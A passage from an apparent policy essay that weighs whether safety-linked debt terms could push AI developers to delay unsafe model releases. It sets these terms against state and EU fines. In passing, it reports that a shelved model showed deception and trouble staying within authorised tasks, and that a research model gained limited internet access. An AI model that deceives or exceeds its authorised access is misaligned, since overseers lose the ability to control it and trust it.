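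Anthropic's credit line and all the convertible notes it has the option to issue total $92 billion. If it borrowed all of that and linked every dollar to the safety test, the required step-up would fall to about three times the usual size. The amount of linked debt therefore matters at least as much as the size of the step-up, and Anthropic currently has no linked debt.

#### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay is the least certain input. If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost Anthropic about $18 million in sales and OpenAI about $14 million. At those rates, a delay of roughly 54 days for Anthropic or 73 days for OpenAI would cost $1 billion.

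The true cost could be much higher, since revenue at both companies rose by almost half in a single quarter and new models probably account for much of that growth. A rival could also win customers during the delay and keep them. On the other hand, a developer that sells less also uses less computing power, so its profit falls by less than its revenue, and some customers will buy later.

Under the 10% assumption, we can convert the usual penalty into days of delay. A 25-basis-point step-up on $10 billion for three years justifies spending $37.5 million to raise the chance of compliance by 50 percentage points. That would pay for two days of delay at Anthropic and fewer than three at OpenAI. Applying the same step-up to all $92 billion would justify about 19 days at Anthropic, which might be enough time to repeat a set of tests or fix a modest fault.

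### Fines and voluntary delays

A step-up of the usual size is larger than the fines that American states can impose on a developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models.

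| Consequence | Maximum |
| --- | --- |
| 25 bp on a $10 billion bond for three years | $75 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At the usual step-up, a developer with only $400 million of linked debt would risk paying an extra $1 million a year, as much as California's highest fine for a single violation. But breaking the state laws can also lead to investigations and lawsuits, while missing a bond's target breaks no law and, in most contracts, isn't a default.

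The maximum European fine is much larger, at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion of revenue. A three-year step-up on $10 billion of debt would have to be 500 basis points to match it. But regulators can decide whether to fine a company and how much, while a step-up is automatic once a reviewer confirms that the company missed its target. If a developer saw only a 5% chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be $75 million, the same as a certain step-up of 25 basis points over three years on that debt.

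Developers have also accepted delays without the threat of a higher coupon. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

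If the decision cost OpenAI a month of the extra revenue in the earlier example, it gave up about $420 million. To justify that through interest alone, over the same three years and with the same 50-point rise, OpenAI would have needed a step-up of about 280 basis points on $10 billion of debt. With the usual step-up of 25 basis points, it would have needed about $111 billion of linked debt, more than 20 times the credit lines described above.

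OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the pause delayed later revenue by the full 11 days, it cost about $150 million on the same assumption, equal to six years of extra interest on a $10 billion bond.

OpenAI also stood to gain from these decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which are faults customers don't want in a product. OpenAI may also have feared an accident, a lawsuit or new regulation. Whatever its reasons, they outweighed a cost many times larger than the usual step-up, so a linked bond would have added almost no incentive in a case like this.

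### Where small penalties might still matter

A small penalty could be enough to motivate measures that cost little. Suppose a developer could ensure it published a safety report on time by hiring a few more people for $2 million. If it had $10 billion of linked debt, a step-up of 25 basis points for one year would cost it $25 million, so the hiring would pay for itself if it raised the chance of publishing on time by at least 8 percentage points. Penalties of the usual size are most likely to work for measures like this, which might also include outside audits or a deadline for correcting the faults they find.

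Developers already have reasons to do most of the inexpensive things a lender might ask for. SB 53, for example, requires several of the documents. Like other issuers, a developer could also choose an easy target, such as releasing a report it already planned to publish. The clause would help only if it covered something inexpensive that the developer would otherwise neglect.

A sum as small as $37.5 million could tip the decision of a board that is almost evenly divided over whether to release a model now or test it for another week. But on the earlier assumption, that sum is worth only two or three days of delay, and no board can estimate the cost of a delay that precisely. A deadline could also weaken testing. If the target is to complete a test by a certain date, a developer that is running late may shorten the test.

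Publicity over a missed target could hurt a developer more than it hurt Enel. A bank or hospital might hesitate to use an AI model after an outside reviewer confirmed a safety failure, whereas electricity customers rarely ask about their supplier's bonds. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue lost 1% of it for a year because customers left, it would lose $500 million, 20 times the extra interest.

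Nearly all of that pressure comes from the review and its publication, and a developer can arrange both without a bond. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became international news without one. A step-up may attract some extra attention from financial journalists, but it may also lead people to think the company has paid what it owed, much as the fine in the Haifa day-care centres made late pickups seem acceptable.

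A penalty could also give the finance department a stake in safety, and safety staff an ally who controls budgets, but that stake would be small compared with other possible savings. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice. Cutting that bill by 1% would save $50 million in a quarter, twice the yearly penalty on a $10 billion bond after a missed safety target. Finance staff might also find it easier to argue for a looser definition of the target than for a safer model.

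#### Companies with heavy debts

A step-up matters more to a company with a lot of debt relative to its revenue. Companies connected with AI data centres raised about $33 billion through long-term notes in a year, and some AI and cryptocurrency borrowers paid up to 9%, according to MEXC's *High-yield bond surge signals rising risk, demand in BTC mining, AI infrastructure* (2026). For a hypothetical data-centre company with $20 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue, a 25-basis-point step-up on all its debt would cost $50 million a year, or 1% of revenue. The same step-up on a $10 billion bond would cost Anthropic about 0.04% of its revenue.

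A data-centre company doesn't decide when a model is safe to release, so a target for the security of its buildings and networks would suit it better. Developers keep their models there, and thieves might try to copy them. The penalty would matter more to a developer with heavy debts, but so would delaying a release, because the developer would need the new model's revenue to pay its interest.

Credit ratings are a more promising route because developers care about them. Bankers have pressed both OpenAI and Anthropic to win investment-grade ratings quickly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic might be rated below investment grade, and *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) describes similar fears among bond investors after the share sale.

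If rating agencies came to treat poor safety as a credit risk, a developer's borrowing costs would rise without any special clause. A fall from A to BBB- would add $75 million a year to the cost of Anthropic's credit line if it were fully drawn, compared with $7.5 million for a 5-basis-point sustainability adjustment. But an agency would lower the rating only for dangers that threatened repayment, and a model could seriously harm other people while its developer remained able to pay its debts.

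### What harsher terms would change

Lenders could make a missed safety target expensive by setting a much larger step-up, stopping further drawing on the loan, or demanding early repayment.

#### A far bigger step-up

The 400-basis-point gap in the Broadcom agreement suggests that a developer will accept a much higher rate when it needs the money and expects to comply with the contract. On a $10 billion bond, a three-year step-up of that size would justify spending $600 million on a measure that raised the chance of compliance by 50 percentage points. On the earlier assumption, $600 million would pay for a delay of about a month at Anthropic or six weeks at OpenAI.

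The developer could avoid the penalty by repaying the bond early. Anthropic's cash at the end of June was 11 times the principal in this example, so the contract would have to apply the same penalty to early repayment. Investors would also hesitate to bet so much against a company that knows its own models far better than they do, as Lefournier argued about large step-ups in general.

A large penalty would also give the developer a reason to bias the measurement it depends on. Anthropic's prospectus warns that, on its internal estimates, it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which would bring extra rules into force under its safety policy. If a step-up of 667 basis points on $10 billion depended on whether the definition had been met, Anthropic's staff would be making a judgment worth $667 million a year to their employer. An outside reviewer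 could check their work but would still depend on the company for access to its models and data. A penalty for reported incidents would be worse, because the developer could avoid it by looking less hard for incidents.

#### A stop on drawing

A lender could instead refuse to lend more money until the developer met the target. This would give the developer some incentive to meet it even if the credit line were undrawn.

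How much losing a loan would hurt depends on the alternatives. After selling $81 billion of shares, Anthropic would be little affected by losing a $15 billion credit line for a few months. The Broadcom facility is harder to replace. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the facility could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease. Spread evenly over five years, $42 billion is $8.4 billion a year. If Anthropic had to borrow one year's worth elsewhere at a rate 4 percentage points higher, it would pay an extra $336 million a year in interest. If it could not raise the money at all, it might lose the chips.

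A stop on drawing loan funds also fits the purpose better than extra interest does, because the lender earns nothing from a missed target and the developer can end the stop by meeting the target. The stop would slow the purchase of computing power at a company that had failed a safety test, which is roughly what someone worried about that failure would want.

#### Early repayment

Under the harshest term, a missed target would count as a default, and lenders could demand all their money back. On a $10 billion bond, the developer would have to repay $10 billion at once. Other debts could then fall due, because a default on one debt often counts as a default on the rest under loan contracts. Anthropic already faces this kind of risk over payments and performance. According to KSL, certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the Broadcom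 facility to pay them.

No developer would knowingly risk having to repay its debt early just to release a model a few weeks sooner. But the threat may be too large for lenders to carry out. Demanding repayment over a late report or a failed test would force a borrower that could still pay its interest into a crisis, and the lenders might lose their principal. They would probably waive the default for a fee. A developer that expected a waiver would treat the threat of early repayment as a moderate penalty of uncertain size.

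#### Why both sides might refuse

Many of Anthropic's financiers profit from its growth. Broadcom sells it chips, and seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26.0 billion of its shares at the offer price. A clause that stopped Anthropic from expanding after a failed safety test would reduce their sales and the value of their Anthropic shares. Banks also have a reason to keep the terms mild, because they compete for the fees on very large deals. Anthropic's prospectus listed 22 underwriters, and a bank that insisted on an unusual safety clause could easily lose its place to another.

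Ordinary bond investors have less of a conflict but may have little interest. According to GlobalCapital's *African states prepare sustainability-linked debt to win investors*, indifference among most investors is probably the main reason companies have lost enthusiasm for sustainability-linked bonds. But the same article reports that Uruguay's linked bond attracted 188 investors, a fifth of them new. A safety-linked bond might also attract new buyers, but a company that has just completed the largest share sale on record doesn't need many more.

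Developers would object that there is no agreed measure of AI safety. Carbon targets are set in tonnes, which an accountant can check, while a safety test can become outdated within months as models improve. A developer would be reluctant to stake billions of dollars for several years on a test that might soon measure the wrong thing. A clause that could suddenly make debt repayable might also worry the rating agencies, from which Anthropic and OpenAI need good ratings. Both companies can raise money without accepting such a clause.

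Governments could take away that choice. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators might make catastrophe cover a condition of a developer's licence, and regulators could require safety clauses in debt in the same way. But a regulator that can withhold a licence could simply order the developer to delay an unsafe model, whether or not the developer had any debt.
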